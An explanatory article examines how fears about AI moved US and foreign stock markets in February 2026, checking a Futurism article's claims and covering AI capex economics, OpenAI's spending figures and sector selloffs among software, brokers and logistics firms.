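# Fear of AI in financial markets and the economy, February 2026

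## What happened in the last week of February 2026

From Monday, February 23 to Friday, February 27, 2026, US share prices swung on news about artificial intelligence and finished slightly lower. Some investors doubted that spending on AI chips and data centers would ever be profitable, while others feared that AI would harm existing companies or jobs. At the end of the week, the technology news site Futurism ran an article that combined these worries into the claim that fear of AI was pulling down the economy.

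### The Futurism article

Nvidia, the chip company at the center of the AI boom and then the most valuable company in the world, reported quarterly revenue 73% higher than a year earlier. Its shares then fell more than 5%, their largest one-day drop since mid-April, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Tangermann's *The Economy Is Lurching Downward as Fear of AI Spreads*. Tangermann read the fall as a sign of doubt about whether the AI industry could keep up its spending on data centers.

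That spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company puts into assets it will use for years. Here those assets are mainly chips, data centers and power supply. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

The article's other main source was CNBC, which had reported that the payments company Block was laying off nearly half its staff and citing AI as the reason. Tangermann added that the three main US share indexes had dropped on Friday and were down for February, with the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite heading for their worst month since March 2025. Producer prices had also risen faster than expected in January, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut a $1.4 trillion spending plan by more than half.

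Tangermann's evidence was thin support for a headline about the economy. It consisted of share prices, one company's layoffs and one inflation reading, with no figures for national output, employment or household spending. Tangermann also wrote that the slumping indexes "painted a dire picture of the broader economy."

A share index tracks the combined price of a set list of companies' shares, so one number can represent a market. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and weights each by its market value, so a large company like Nvidia moves it far more than a small member does. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies dominate. The Dow Jones Industrial Average has only 30 members and weights each by the price of one share, which is one reason it can rise on a day when the others fall.

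An economy shrinks when a country produces fewer goods and services than before. A share price is something else, the amount that buyers will pay today for a claim on a company's future profits. It can drop because investors had hoped for too much, or because they now expect interest rates to stay high, while the company goes on selling exactly as much as it did last month. (A deep and lasting fall in share prices can do economic damage, since households that feel poorer spend less and companies find it harder to raise money. The falls in question here were much smaller than that.)

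Two cases from around that week show how far share prices and the economy can diverge. On Friday, February 20, the S&P 500 rose 0.7% despite reports that US growth was slowing and inflation was picking up, according to the Associated Press' daily market summary, *How major US stock indexes fared* (2026). A week later, Block's shares jumped 16.8% on news that it would lay off more than 4,000 employees.

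### The week day by day

The table shows each index's closing level, with the day's change in brackets. It starts with the last trading day of January because changes for February as a whole are measured from that day's close.

| Close | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, January 30 | 6,939.03 | 48,892.47 | 23,461.82 |
| Friday, February 20 | 6,909.51 | 49,625.97 | 22,886.07 |
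| Monday, February 23 | 6,837.75 (−1.0%) | 48,804.06 (−1.7%) | 22,627.27 (−1.1%) |
| Tuesday, February 24 | 6,890.07 (+0.8%) | 49,174.50 (+0.8%) | 22,863.68 (+1.0%) |
| Wednesday, February 25 | 6,946.13 (+0.8%) | 49,482.15 (+0.6%) | 23,152.08 (+1.3%) |
| Thursday, February 26 | 6,908.86 (−0.5%) | 49,499.20 (+0.03%) | 22,878.38 (−1.2%) |
| Friday, February 27 | 6,878.88 (−0.4%) | 48,977.92 (−1.1%) | 22,668.21 (−0.9%) |
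| Change over the week | −0.4% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Change over February | −0.9% | +0.2% | −3.4% |

The trouble started on Sunday, February 22, when Citrini Research, an investment research firm that publishes on Substack, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is a fictional memo written as if from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce and consumer spending has collapsed. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", and Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending the Stock Market Spiraling* quoted that description in its account of the next day's trading.

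On Monday the Dow lost 821.91 points, or 1.66%, and the other two indexes lost about 1% each. Software and cybersecurity companies took some of the heaviest losses, and IBM had its worst day since 2000. Gizmodo also listed falls at the delivery companies DoorDash and Uber and at the card companies American Express, Visa and Mastercard. Reporters were already calling this kind of selling, in which investors drop the shares of any company they think AI could hurt, the "AI scare" trade. In *The week the AI scare turned real*, a review of the week for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) took Monday as proof that the trade was real, "at least in readers' minds."

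It is hard to say how much of Monday's fall was caused by Citrini's piece. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs, and Trump had responded with new ones, which he then raised. Both the Associated Press and The National's *US markets end lower amid revived tariff concerns and AI displacement fears* (2026) named tariffs and AI as causes of Monday's losses.

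Stocks recovered quickly. On Tuesday the chipmaker AMD announced a multiyear deal to supply Meta with AI chips, IBM won back some of its loss, and the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of what it had lost the day before, the Associated Press reported. Another rise on Wednesday took the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq above their levels before the Citrini memo, though the Dow was still 144 points below its own. Nvidia's shares, which had helped lead the rise, closed at a three-month high. The title of Choe's *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon* (2026) attributes the recovery to the company's results, but Nvidia was due to report only after Wednesday's trading ended, as the Associated Press noted that day, so the gains came from hope about the results.

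Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended on January 25, up 73% from a year earlier, with $62.3 billion of it from data centers. Its guidance, or own forecast, for the following quarter was revenue of $78.0 billion, plus or minus 2%. That was above the $72.60 billion that analysts had expected on average, according to Reuters' *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors* (2026).

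Nvidia's shares nonetheless fell 5.46% on Thursday. The S&P 500 lost 0.5% and the Nasdaq 1.2%, though most of the shares in the S&P 500 rose. Nvidia alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the S&P 500's fall, Choe reported, because it has the largest weight in the index. The Dow rose 17 points, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, also gained. Software shares, which investors had dumped on Monday, went up. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, gained 4% after reporting better profits than analysts expected.

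On Monday investors had sold shares in companies that AI might replace. On Thursday they bought back shares in some of these companies and sold shares in the company that had profited most from AI.

Block announced its layoffs that evening, and on Friday both groups fell together. Nvidia fell another 4.2%, to about 9.4% below Wednesday's close, and Salesforce lost more than half of Thursday's gain. Investment firms that had bought software companies or lent them money also fell, with Apollo Global Management down 8.6% and Blue Owl Capital down 6%, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026). The same report named two causes unrelated to AI, which were growing tension between the United States and Iran and higher-than-expected producer inflation. The producer price index, which tracks the prices that US producers charge, was 2.9% higher in January than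 a year earlier, while economists had expected a 1.6% rise.

On Saturday the United States and Israel struck Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at US bases in the region, according to Invesco's *Nasdaq 100 Index commentary February 2026* (2026). Friday's closing prices were the last before the fighting, so the difference between them and March prices includes the effect of the war as well as any effect of AI.

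### How the article's claims hold up

Most of the claims are correct. Nvidia's revenue growth, the size of its share price fall, the jump in Block's shares and the surprise in producer prices all match the company's release or the agencies' final reports. The three main indexes all fell on Friday.

The claim that all three indexes were down for February is wrong by the final figures. The Dow closed on Friday at 48,977.92, about 85 points above its level at the end of January, and S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026) lists it as up 0.2% for the month. The most likely explanation is that Tangermann was writing before the market closed. The Dow had to drop more than 607 points on Friday to end February with a loss. An early version of the Associated Press' *US stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026) had it down 727 points at 12:38 p.m. in New York, and Briefing.com's *Stock Market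 Update* (2026) put it at 48,849.86 at 1:05 p.m., still about 43 points below the January close. It finished the day down 521 points. At lunchtime, then, all three indexes were down for the month, and Tangermann's phrase that two of them were "on pace" for their worst month also suggests that trading had not finished.

As forecast, the S&P 500 had its largest monthly decline since March 2025, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *S&P 500 Falls 0.87% This Month to 6878.88* (2026). Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq on track for biggest monthly drop in a year* (Mathur and Chauhan, 2026) made the same forecast for the Nasdaq on Friday, and the index ended the month 3.4% lower.

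The S&P 500 lost less than 1% in February. That was enough to make the month its "worst since March 2025" because the index had fallen in only one of the previous nine months. Dow Jones Newswires also reported that Friday's close was just 1.43% below the record close on January 27. "Lurching downward" is a strong phrase for that. It suits the Nasdaq somewhat better and software shares best. On Thursday, even after a good day, a widely followed software fund was still down 22.6% for the year, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia beats Wall Street but sellers drag down market* (2026).

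### The falls in proportion

After Thursday's trading, the S&P 500 was still up 0.93% for the year. *U.S. stocks are being battered by 'AI derangement syndrome'* (Edwards, 2026), another Fortune article, compared that with a 6.7% rise in the equal-weighted version of the index, which gives every company the same weight regardless of size. The average large US company had therefore done rather well on the stock market in 2026, while a handful of the very biggest had held the main index back. *Market dispersion widens as mega-caps stumble, equal-weight index takes lead* (Scheid, 2026) attributed the gap between the two indexes to investors' unease about a possible AI bubble.

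The pattern was the same in February alone. Seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, according to S&P Global. Utilities rose 9.9%, with all 31 companies in the sector gaining, while information technology fell 4%. Investors call this rotation, meaning that money moves from one group of shares to another without leaving the market. If investors were selling shares of all kinds, as they might before a recession, most sectors would probably fall.

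Foreign markets had done better still. Edwards reported gains for the year so far of nearly 10% for Britain's FTSE 100, 6.5% for the STOXX Europe 600, nearly 14% for Japan's Nikkei 225 and 45% for South Korea's Kospi. The Jamaica Gleaner, which included the Kospi's 3.7% rise on Thursday, put the index's gain at nearly 50%. Over February, with dividends included, shares in developed countries outside North America returned 4.6% and those in emerging markets 5.5%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.8%, according to YCharts' *Monthly Market Wrap February 2026* (2026).

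Edwards concluded that AI-linked technology shares were dragging down the US market, and that it would be better off without them. That is fair as arithmetic for the year up to that point. But investors seem to have been changing their minds about which companies would gain from AI, and what their shares were worth, more than they were giving up on AI. Technology-related shares drove the Kospi's record on Thursday, the same day that Nvidia sank. In the United States, six of the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in February were information technology companies, although the sector as a whole lost ground.

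The phrase "fear of AI" hides those differences, because it covers worries that rest on nearly opposite views of the technology. Someone who thinks that data centers will never pay for themselves tends to believe that AI will prove less useful, or less profitable, than its builders hope. Someone who expects it to empty offices believes that it will work extremely well. Three worries were in play that week:

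- The overinvestment worry, which people often call the AI bubble, is that spending on AI chips and data centers will not earn enough to justify it.
- The business-disruption worry is that AI will take customers or pricing power away from existing companies, such as those that sell software.
- The job-loss worry is that AI will replace workers on a large scale, and that people without wages will then stop spending.

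## The worry that AI spending would not pay

Worry about overinvestment grew sharply in late January and early February 2026, when the big technology companies reported their results for the last quarter of 2025. Sales were mostly strong, but investors were troubled by how much the companies planned to spend and how long the money would take to come back. In mid-February, after two weeks of heavy selling, Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, quoted Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise. He described shareholders who had once been content to wait: "Now they want to know more immediately when the payback will come."

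### The spending plans

Microsoft and Meta reported on January 28, Alphabet on February 4 and Amazon on February 5. The capex figures in the table come from Microsoft (2026), Meta (2026), Amazon (2026) and, for Alphabet, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the table gives its latest quarter instead of a calendar year.

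| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | First share reaction | By mid-February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $37.5 billion in October–December alone | – | Down nearly 10% the next day | Down more than 16% |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | Up more than 11% | Down 13% since that jump |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | Down 6%, up 2%, then down 0.4% after hours | Down 11% from a recent peak |
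| Amazon | $131.8 billion | About $200 billion | Down about 11% after hours | Down more than 16% |

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon plan to spend a combined $490 billion to $520 billion. Four quarters of spending at Microsoft's latest rate would add $150 billion, bringing the total to roughly $650 billion. *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (Henderson, 2026) gave the same figure for the four companies together. *AI Spending by U.S. Companies Have Fund Managers Looking Overseas for Stocks* (Barron's, 2026) put the increase over 2025 at 60%.

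Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, used the same $650 billion as its figure for AI capex and equated it with 2% of US GDP. The figure is a fair guide to the scale of the spending, but not all of the money goes to AI or stays in the United States. Amazon's total includes the warehouses and delivery network of its shopping business (GeekWire, 2026), and Microsoft announced data center investments in seven countries in a single quarter.

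Shareholders did not judge the spending plans by size alone. Meta said it might nearly double its capital spending and its shares jumped, apparently because its revenue had just grown 24%. Microsoft's shares had their steepest one-day fall in almost six years, according to Henderson, and Rallies' *Microsoft Q2 Revenue Rises 16.8% Yet Shares Fall 10% on Power Constraints* linked the fall to its cloud business, Azure, which grew 39% when many investors had expected 40%. Amazon planned to spend about $50 billion more than analysts had forecast, and its shares had their worst day in six months, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) reported. By mid-February even Meta's shares had lost their gain. The four companies had together lost nearly $1.5 trillion in market value, by Wittenstein and Vlastelica's count.

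### How heavy spending turns into a problem

A company that buys a chip pays for it at once, but subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the chip. Accountants call each year's share depreciation. A $100 chip with a five-year life lowers profit by $20 a year. Profits can look healthy in a year of heavy buying because most of the cost will be subtracted in later years, whether or not customers spend enough to cover it.

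Chips make this more pressing than buildings do, because they wear out or become outdated much sooner. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capex in the quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The rest went on assets that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected to support sales for 15 years or more. Alphabet spent about 60% of its capex on servers.

Amazon's net income rose 31% to $77.7 billion in 2025, but its free cash flow, the cash the business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment, fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Amazon attributed the extra spending mainly to AI. The delayed costs of such investment were also starting to appear in companies' expenses. Meta expected total expenses of $162–169 billion in 2026, up from $117.7 billion in 2025, with infrastructure, including depreciation, as the largest cause of the increase. It still forecast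 a higher operating profit than in 2025.

Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, 20% more than the year before. That cash flow would need to grow about 43% in 2026 to cover $200 billion of capex. Another year of 20% growth would leave the company roughly $33 billion short. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, a chief investment officer at UBS Wealth Management, calculated that capex would take almost all of the hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. UBS lowered its rating on technology shares to neutral on February 10, partly because it thought the pace of spending was unsustainable.

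A company in that position can use its savings, sell new shares or borrow. Meta raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last three months of 2025, which doubled its long-term debt to $58.7 billion. Amazon raised $14.9 billion in the same quarter, after raising no long-term debt in 2024. Lenders had begun to charge more for the risk. The spread on hyperscalers' bonds, the extra interest they pay compared with government bonds, had reached a three-year high, according to Fortune (2026).

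None of this put the largest companies near distress. Meta's $81.6 billion of cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt. But a company that borrows for a bad investment, instead of using spare cash, can hurt its lenders as well as its shareholders.

### Companies that fund their own customers

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to using Nvidia chips in at least 10 gigawatts of data centers, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who has tallied OpenAI's contracts. (The industry describes the size of data centers by their electrical power, measured in gigawatts.) Amazon, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, was also an investor in the company, and The Decoder noted that both Amazon and Nvidia gain when OpenAI spends their capital on their products.

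AMD used a different arrangement. Goldman (2026) reported in *Nvidia's earnings are the next big test for AI sentiment* that AMD's February deal to supply Meta gave Meta an option on up to 10% of AMD's shares, similar to the terms AMD agreed with OpenAI in October. If the option proves valuable, it works as a discount on the chips.

In these deals, the supplier's revenue rises before anyone outside the companies involved has paid more for AI, so its sales are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. Suppliers have long helped customers to pay, however, and the chips and data centers are real. The deals also make the companies depend on one another. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted future sales. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. If OpenAI could not raise enough money to honor its contracts,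 Microsoft would lose expected sales and its stake would lose value at the same time. The rest of the backlog, about $344 billion, had grown 28% in a year, so Microsoft did not depend on OpenAI alone.

### What $650 billion would have to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the 2026 plans would require. Suppose the companies spend the whole $650 billion at the start, everything they buy lasts five years and is then worthless, and investors want a return of 10% a year. Suppose also that 50 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, before counting the cost of the chips and buildings. The calculation ignores tax.

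Just to recover the money, the companies would need $650 billion ÷ 5 = $130 billion a year. To earn 10% on the money still tied up as well, they would need a level yearly payment, which the standard loan formula gives:

650 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $171 billion a year

Only half of revenue is left to make that payment, so revenue has to be twice as large, about $343 billion a year for five years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud business, had revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025.

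The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, above all on how long the chips stay useful:

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| As above | $343 billion |
| Assets last three years instead of five | $523 billion |
| 40 cents of each dollar left after running costs | $429 billion |
| A third of the money buys assets that last 15 years | $286 billion for the first five years |

The last row is close to the mix that Microsoft described, and is probably the most realistic of the four. Each row covers a single year's spending. If the companies spent $650 billion every year, then under the first set of assumptions they would eventually need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year, because five rounds of investment would overlap.

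However, not all of that revenue would have to come from selling AI. Some of the capex replaces old servers that support existing sales. Meta mostly sells advertising, and its advertising revenue rose by about $36 billion in 2025. If AI helps Meta choose which ads to show, part of the return on its AI spending will appear in its advertising revenue. Outsiders can hardly separate that part from ordinary growth, so the worry is equally hard to confirm or dismiss.

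### OpenAI's smaller number

Tangermann also cited OpenAI's reduced spending plan as a sign of trouble. The earlier, larger figure dated from October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. That would buy roughly 30 gigawatts of data center capacity and included deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle, according to an Axios report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025) quotes a November post in which Altman gave the time span as eight years.

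On February 20, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was now telling investors it planned to spend a smaller amount, about $600 billion, by 2030.

Going from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is a cut of 57%, but the first figure covers eight years and the second covers five, from 2026 to 2030. Spread evenly, they come to $175 billion and $120 billion a year, a cut of about 31%. Even 31% may overstate the cut, because OpenAI's contracts start small, and a large part of the $1.4 trillion may always have been due after 2030. Tunguz modeled one contract as costing $2 billion in 2025, $10 billion in 2028 and $60 billion in 2030.

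The two figures also measure slightly different things. Altman added up commitments to suppliers, while the $600 billion was a spending plan for investors. Ghaffary did not mention any canceled contract.

OpenAI's other forecasts from that month point the opposite way. According to The Information, it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, and its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it takes in, to be more than twice what it had previously predicted. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) lists a burn of $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, up from $17 billion and $35 billion in the previous autumn's forecast. OpenAI did not expect to take in more cash than it spent until 2030.

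Those forecasts were a better reason to worry about overinvestment than the supposed cut. They depended on revenue growing from $13.1 billion in 2025 to more than $280 billion in 2030, or about 85% a year for five years. OpenAI had slightly beaten its revenue forecast for 2025, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 33%, below its target of 46%.

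### Who thought companies were overinvesting

Bank of America's monthly survey, conducted between February 6 and 12, questioned 162 fund managers who managed $440 billion. About 35% said that companies were investing too much, which Henderson reported as the highest share in two decades of data. Barron's instead reported the 35% as the share who said that chief executives should strengthen their balance sheets before making new investments. A quarter named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage, and 30% thought that big technology companies' capital spending on AI was the most likely source of a credit crisis.

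The worry was a few months old by then. In the bank's November 2025 survey, the share of respondents who thought companies were overinvesting was 20 percentage points larger than the share who thought they were underinvesting, the first such result since August 2005, Fortune (2025) reported. The bank linked the change to the size and financing of the AI boom.

The managers did not act as if they expected a crash. They were more bullish in February than at any time since June 2021, and they held just 3.4% of their portfolios in cash, barely above January's record low, according to *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* (Masoni, 2026). They had cut back on technology shares, but those holding more than usual still outnumbered those holding less. Most of them evidently thought the spending was a risk they could manage by shifting their holdings.

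Some analysts were gloomier. Fortune reported that Bank of America's US stock strategists expected the strain to end in an "AI air pocket" later in 2026. An analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson warned that the race to build could end in failure for every company in it, according to Oninvest's *Amazon didn't impress the market with the report* (2026). Bobby Ocampo, co-founder of the investment firm Blueprint Equity, thought the selling had become irrational but called the underlying concerns legitimate, since many AI companies were competing for market share and were not meant to be very profitable soon.

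Technology executives disagreed that the money would be wasted, but some expected much of the payoff to come later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that ordinary business uses of AI might become the largest and most lasting source of demand, and that most of this demand had yet to arrive.

### The spenders' reply

The companies answered that they could not build fast enough. Hood said that Microsoft's customers wanted more computing capacity than it could supply, and that the shortage would last until at least the end of June, according to Tunguz's review of the results. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected shortages throughout 2026. When asked what kept him awake at night, he named computing capacity and the power, land and supply chains needed to expand it. An OpenAI spokesman had made the same point in November, in a statement to the Wall Street Journal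 that Fortune (2025) quoted.

They could also point to signed contracts. Alphabet's cloud backlog had more than doubled in a year to $240 billion, and AWS's had risen 40% to $244 billion. On depreciation, Hood and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company had already sold the capacity of its short-lived processors, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Growth Drives Both Revenue and Massive Capital Expenditure*. If so, Microsoft faced less risk that demand would fade before the chips wore out, but more risk that a big customer would be unable to pay.

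Jassy gave the fullest defense of the spending, saying that Amazon's plan was not "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", meaning a pursuit of sales without regard for profit. He expected strong returns like those AWS had produced before. CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported that Amazon was quickly earning revenue from new capacity. AWS grew 24% in the quarter, its fastest pace in more than three years, with an operating margin of 35%.

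Those results are strong evidence that the data centers would not stand empty, but weaker evidence about returns, because the AWS margin combines AI with older, more settled cloud services, and a shortage shows only that customers want more at the current price. High demand can even make a business less profitable. In 2025, more people used OpenAI's products than it had expected, so it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice, and its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%.

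## The worry that AI would ruin existing businesses

Shareholders in Microsoft and Amazon worried that AI would not earn enough, while shareholders in software companies worried that it would work well enough to take their customers. Investors began selling software stocks at the start of February. From Monday, February 9 to Thursday, February 12, the selling spread to a new industry every day.

### Software first

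On Friday, January 30, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work. A plugin bundles instructions, commands and connections to a company's data so Claude can act as a specialist in a field such as sales or finance. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*.

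Investors reacted the following Tuesday. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost 19.7% and the financial data company FactSet lost 10.5%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, was down nearly 18% during the day. Among its European rivals, RELX fell 14% and Wolters Kluwer fell about 13%. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that most investors they had spoken to expected specialized AI tools to slow the growth of Thomson Reuters' legal business.

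That business brought in roughly half of the company's revenue, but Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described the threat as mainly to the software that automates lawyers' routine work, and less to the database. The trade site Artificial Lawyer ran the headline *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026). A law firm can review a contract with a general AI model, but it still needs a reliable collection of cases to check a precedent. However, the routine-work software had become a major source of the growth shareholders were counting on.

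The plugins sped up a decline that had already begun. RELX shares had almost halved in a year, and Thomson Reuters had dropped about 22% in 2025. By February 13, the S&P 500's software and services index had lost about $2 trillion in value since its October peak, half of it in the previous two weeks, according to Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026). The project management software company Atlassian was down 47% for the year, the tax software company Intuit 40% and Salesforce about 30%.

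### Losing value before losing customers

AppLovin, which sells advertising software, reported a higher profit than analysts expected, but its shares then fell 19.7% on February 12. Its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, complained of "a real disconnect between market sentiment and the reality of our business" (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). He may have been right about the business, but most of a share's value depends on profits many years away.

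Suppose a subscription company will earn $100 million for its shareholders next year. Investors expect that amount to grow by 5% a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 10% a year. The standard formula divides next year's profit by the gap between the two rates:

100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $2,000 million

Only about 21% of that value comes from the next five years of profit, and about 63% comes from profits more than ten years away. Now suppose that investors lower their growth forecast to 3%:

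100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $1,429 million

The company is worth 29% less, although next year's profit is the same and no customer has left. With no growth at all, it would be worth half as much as before. The S&P 500's software sector had fallen 27% since October, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026). The example is crude, since no company grows at one rate forever, but it shows that a modest change in expectations about the distant future could produce a fall of that size.

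Doubt about a company's growth lowers its value just as a lower growth forecast does. If investors still expect 5% growth but want a 12% return because they feel less sure of it, the formula again gives $1,429 million. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that software was losing its "visibility premium", the extra price investors pay for revenue they can predict.

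Investors had several reasons to expect slower growth. AI coding tools make it cheaper for a customer to write its own version of a program. Even if the customer never does so, a believable threat is enough to win a discount at renewal. Customers can also buy directly from an AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) said the danger was greatest for vendors whose product is little more than a "wrapper" around someone else's model.

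McMullan's own concern was per-user pricing. A client with 1,000 employees that pays $600 a year for each spends $600,000. If AI lets the client cut 200 jobs, the bill drops to $480,000, even if everyone who remains likes the software. The vendor could raise its price or charge by usage, but it would have to persuade the client to accept the change just as cheaper alternatives were appearing.

### A new industry every day

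The falls in the table come from Towfighi's *Why the 'AI scare trade' might not be done*, except those of Willis Towers Watson and Aon, which come from Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026).

| Date | Industry | What set it off | Share price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Insurance brokers | Insurance apps inside ChatGPT from Insurify and Tuio | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.85%, Aon 9.3% |
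| February 10 | Wealth managers | A tax-planning tool from Altruist | LPL Financial 8.75%, Raymond James 8.31%, Charles Schwab 7.42% |
| February 11–12 | Property services | No product release | Over two days: Cushman & Wakefield 24%, CBRE 20%, Jones Lang LaSalle 19% |
| February 12 | Trucking and logistics | A claim by Algorhythm Holdings about its freight software | RXO 20.45%, C.H. Robinson 14.54% |

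Most of these companies are intermediaries. They earn fees by knowing a market better than their clients do, which takes many skilled people. Jade Rahmani, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods (KBW), thought investors were looking for "high-fee, labor-intensive business models" like these that AI might undercut.

**Insurance brokers.** Insurify's app let people compare car insurance prices in ChatGPT, and an app from Tuio, a Spanish insurer, offered home insurance quotes there. Investors reasoned that people who could compare policies in ChatGPT might stop using brokers, and brokers' shares fell on a day when the S&P 500 rose. But neither app sold policies inside ChatGPT, and Americans could not use Tuio's, as Divine pointed out in *Stock Shock*.

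The big brokers also had little of this business to lose. Cindy Chen, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, said the brokers' corporate clients have complex risks and often need custom policies, which AI could not yet arrange. Even Insurify's co-founder, Giorgos Zacharia, told Ross (2026) that the selling might be an "overreaction". In March, Gallagher told investors it had identified about $200 million of premiums as more susceptible to AI. Tracy Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research estimated that the revenue at stake was roughly 1% of Gallagher's total.

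Others thought the danger was real but narrower or further off. Bob Jian Huang of Morgan Stanley expected AI to disrupt sales of simple products, such as car and home insurance, within five years, and the better brokers to use it to improve their work. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company built the technology behind Tuio's app, believed that in ten years AI would be able to match buyers and insurers even for complex risks, though he has an interest in that outcome. The share of Insurify's new customers who said they had found it through AI chats did rise from 0.15% in the first half of 2025 to 5.7% a year later, according to Insurify (2026). But that growth was in car insurance, and is weak evidence about the corporate business that Aon and Gallagher depend on. On April 17, six large brokers' shares were still below their February 6 prices, while the S&P 500 had gained 2.8%.

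Altruist sells financial advisers an AI tool that reads a client's tax returns, pay stubs and account statements and drafts a tax strategy within minutes. The tool's immediate effect is to help advisers, but Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence attributed the fall in wealth managers' shares to the worry that competition would then force advisers to pass on the savings as lower fees, and that some firms would lose clients to others. InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities* (2026), which quoted him, also reported that the tool had been available since February 6, four days before the shares fell. DWealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) reported that other companies had sold similar tools for years.

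**Property services.** CBRE and its rivals arrange office leases and sales and manage buildings. On the second day of selling, CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, made matters worse by telling analysts that if AI reduced the number of office workers, companies would need less office space. He called it a long-term trend. CoStar reported that analysts at Raymond James agreed there was some long-term risk to office demand, but thought AI was "highly unlikely" to disrupt CBRE's own business. Rahmani wrote that the selling might overstate the immediate risk to complex deals. A month later, the companies' valuations had hardly recovered, according to DW.

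**Trucking and logistics.** Algorhythm, which until recently sold karaoke machines, had a market value of about $6 million. It said its SemiCab software had helped customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. C.H. Robinson and RXO make money by matching cargo with trucks, so software that did this with far fewer people could drive down their fees. But the figure was Algorhythm's own claim, and analysts at Jefferies said the large firms' private freight data and physical networks would continue to protect them. The selling of logistics shares still spread to Europe, where Denmark's DSV fell 11% and Switzerland's Kuehne + Nagel fell 13%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'*.

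### Cybersecurity and IBM

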